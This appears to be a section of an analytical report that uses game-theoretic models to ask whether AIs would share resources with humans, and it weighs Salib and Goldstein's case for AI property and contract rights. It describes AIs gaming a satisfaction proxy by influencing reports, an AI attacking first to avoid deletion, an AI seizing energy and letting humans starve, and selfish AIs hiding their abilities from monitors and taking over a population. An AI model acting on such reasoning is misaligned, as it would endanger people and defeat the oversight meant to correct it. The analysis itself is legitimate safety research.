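The fidelity ψ is the part of the proxy that follows how people are really doing. An AI that cares about the proxy with a coefficient of λ bargains like one that cares about the human payoff itself with a coefficient of ψλ. If half the proxy is unresponsive, the AI in the example needs a λ of 181 instead of 91.

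This proxy failure is mild because the rest of the proxy never changes. If an AI could raise reported satisfaction by influencing the reports, it might spend resources on that and leave people with less than the formula predicts.

### Leaving the giving to another AI

Several caring AIs aren't necessarily better for humans than one. When one AI gives resources to humans, all the AIs that care about humans benefit, so each would rather another did the giving. Two AIs with λ = 120 that split the resources give humans 43 percent of the total, the same share that one such AI would give if it held everything.

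When the AIs care to different degrees, the one that cares most gives first. Suppose two AIs each control half the resources, one with λ = 200 and the other with λ = 60. The first gives humans everything it has. Humans then have 50 percent of the resources, far more than the second AI would have given them, so the second AI gives nothing.

If AIs grow in proportion to what they keep, the generous one stops growing while the other continues. The human share then falls with the generous AI's share of the total, from 50 percent to about 20 percent, when the second AI starts to contribute. Mohseni proves that a single AI with some resources and too little care is enough to reduce humans to their old payoff or below. This may not happen if all the AIs care equally, because they may then give the same fraction and grow at the same rate.

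### The case for trade and legal rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, are more hopeful about mutual benefit between unequal parties. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting means trying to permanently disable or destroy the other side. The payoffs are those used throughout this report, multiplied by a thousand. Under current law, an AI system is property that its owner may delete at will. A capable AI with its own goals would therefore have little to lose by attacking first, and humans would have reason to do the same.

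They argue that a legal right not to be deleted wouldn't solve this, because it only transfers value from humans to AIs, so AIs would expect humans to withdraw it. They propose giving AIs the rights companies have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, because trade creates value for both sides. In their model, each exchange earns each party 3 points, while attacking a peaceful partner earns 5,000 points once and ends all trade. Trading has earned more than attacking after 1,667 exchanges.

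Courts can enforce a contract to swap a vaccine formula for computing time, but they couldn't enforce an agreement between humans and AIs not to destroy each other, because no court would survive a successful attack. An AI with property also has something to lose, so fines and bans could deter it from breaking other laws.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just require more exchanges, but discounting can make any number of exchanges insufficient. If another exchange follows each one with probability w, the total value of trading is 3/(1 − w). This exceeds 5,000 only if w is above 0.9994. An economy with millions of exchanges a day could easily meet this condition, but an AI that expects to stop needing people soon might not.

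They answer that worry with comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she does better to pay a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that is short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better, because that frees computing power for things it values more. As AIs become more capable, their computing time becomes more valuable, and so may human help.

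The argument fails if the AI is short of something people need to live, such as energy. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that such an AI would have reason to take the power supply and let humans starve.

War would also destroy resources. If a fifth were lost and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40 percent of the original total, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each more than that. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. However, neither community there had stopped needing the other, and Mohseni worries about cases where one side does.

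*Against Coercion* (2026) also favours legal personhood for AIs, including ownership of their own weights and the computing resources they need to exist. It suggests that AIs would value this partly as protection from one another. That would give them a reason to uphold the law that doesn't depend on human work, but a law that protects AIs from one another might not protect humans.

### Which assumptions decide between them?

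Salib and Goldstein compare peace with war, while Mohseni compares peace with life before AI, so the two arguments are partly about different questions. At θ = 0.8, a deal that gives humans nearly 20 percent of the resources is worth almost 0.45 to them, which is more than the 0.32 they would get if bargaining failed but less than the 0.63 they started with. Trade could therefore keep the peace and still leave humans worse off than before AI. Salib and Goldstein also exclude AIs so powerful that they neither need humans nor risk anything by attacking them.

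One disputed assumption concerns how much value human work keeps. Comparative advantage implies that humans add something, so θ stays below 1, but what they add must also be worth more than the share of resources they live on. Growth could make that share very small. If AI made resources 20 times as productive for humans, they would need only 5 percent of them to match their old payoff, and exchange could keep them above it until θ reached 0.95. Mohseni replies that technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only up to a point.

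Enforcement matters just as much. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a superintelligence that can steal what humans produce. In the model, humans who expect theft produce only enough to live on, and trade happens only if the superintelligence pays in advance. According to *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), any proposal for AI rights worth considering would preserve people's right to have their governments protect them from AI harms. Governments could do little to provide that protection if they could no longer restrain the AIs.

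Salib and Goldstein suggest ways to ensure that an AI would still lose a lot by attacking humans, such as a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. In Mohseni's model, this works as long as the damage grows as fast as the amount the AI can produce. If another AI enforces the law instead, the outcome depends on how much that AI cares about humans.

Humans who don't trust an AI's later terms may also stop its development while they can, even when a binding promise would have left both sides better off. In one of Mohseni's examples, they stop it in 65 percent of the possible later situations if the AI doesn't care about them. If it does care, with λ = 4, the figure rises to 86 percent, because the current deal is better and they have more to protect. The figure falls to zero only once λ is above about 200.

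Finally, AIs that care about humans have to compete with AIs that don't. An AI that leaves a third of its resources to humans grows more slowly than one that leaves nothing, unless the selfish AI can expect to lose at least a third of its resources in penalties. If each penalty takes half of a selfish AI's resources, monitors have to catch at least two thirds of selfish AIs to remove their advantage.

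If the monitors are AIs drawn from the same population, detection gets worse as selfish AIs spread. Suppose monitors catch 90 percent of selfish AIs when there are few of them. Selfish AIs then die out if they start below about 26 percent of the population and take over if they start above it. Monitors from outside the population avoid this tipping point, but they still have to catch two thirds of the selfish AIs, including those that have learned to hide their abilities.
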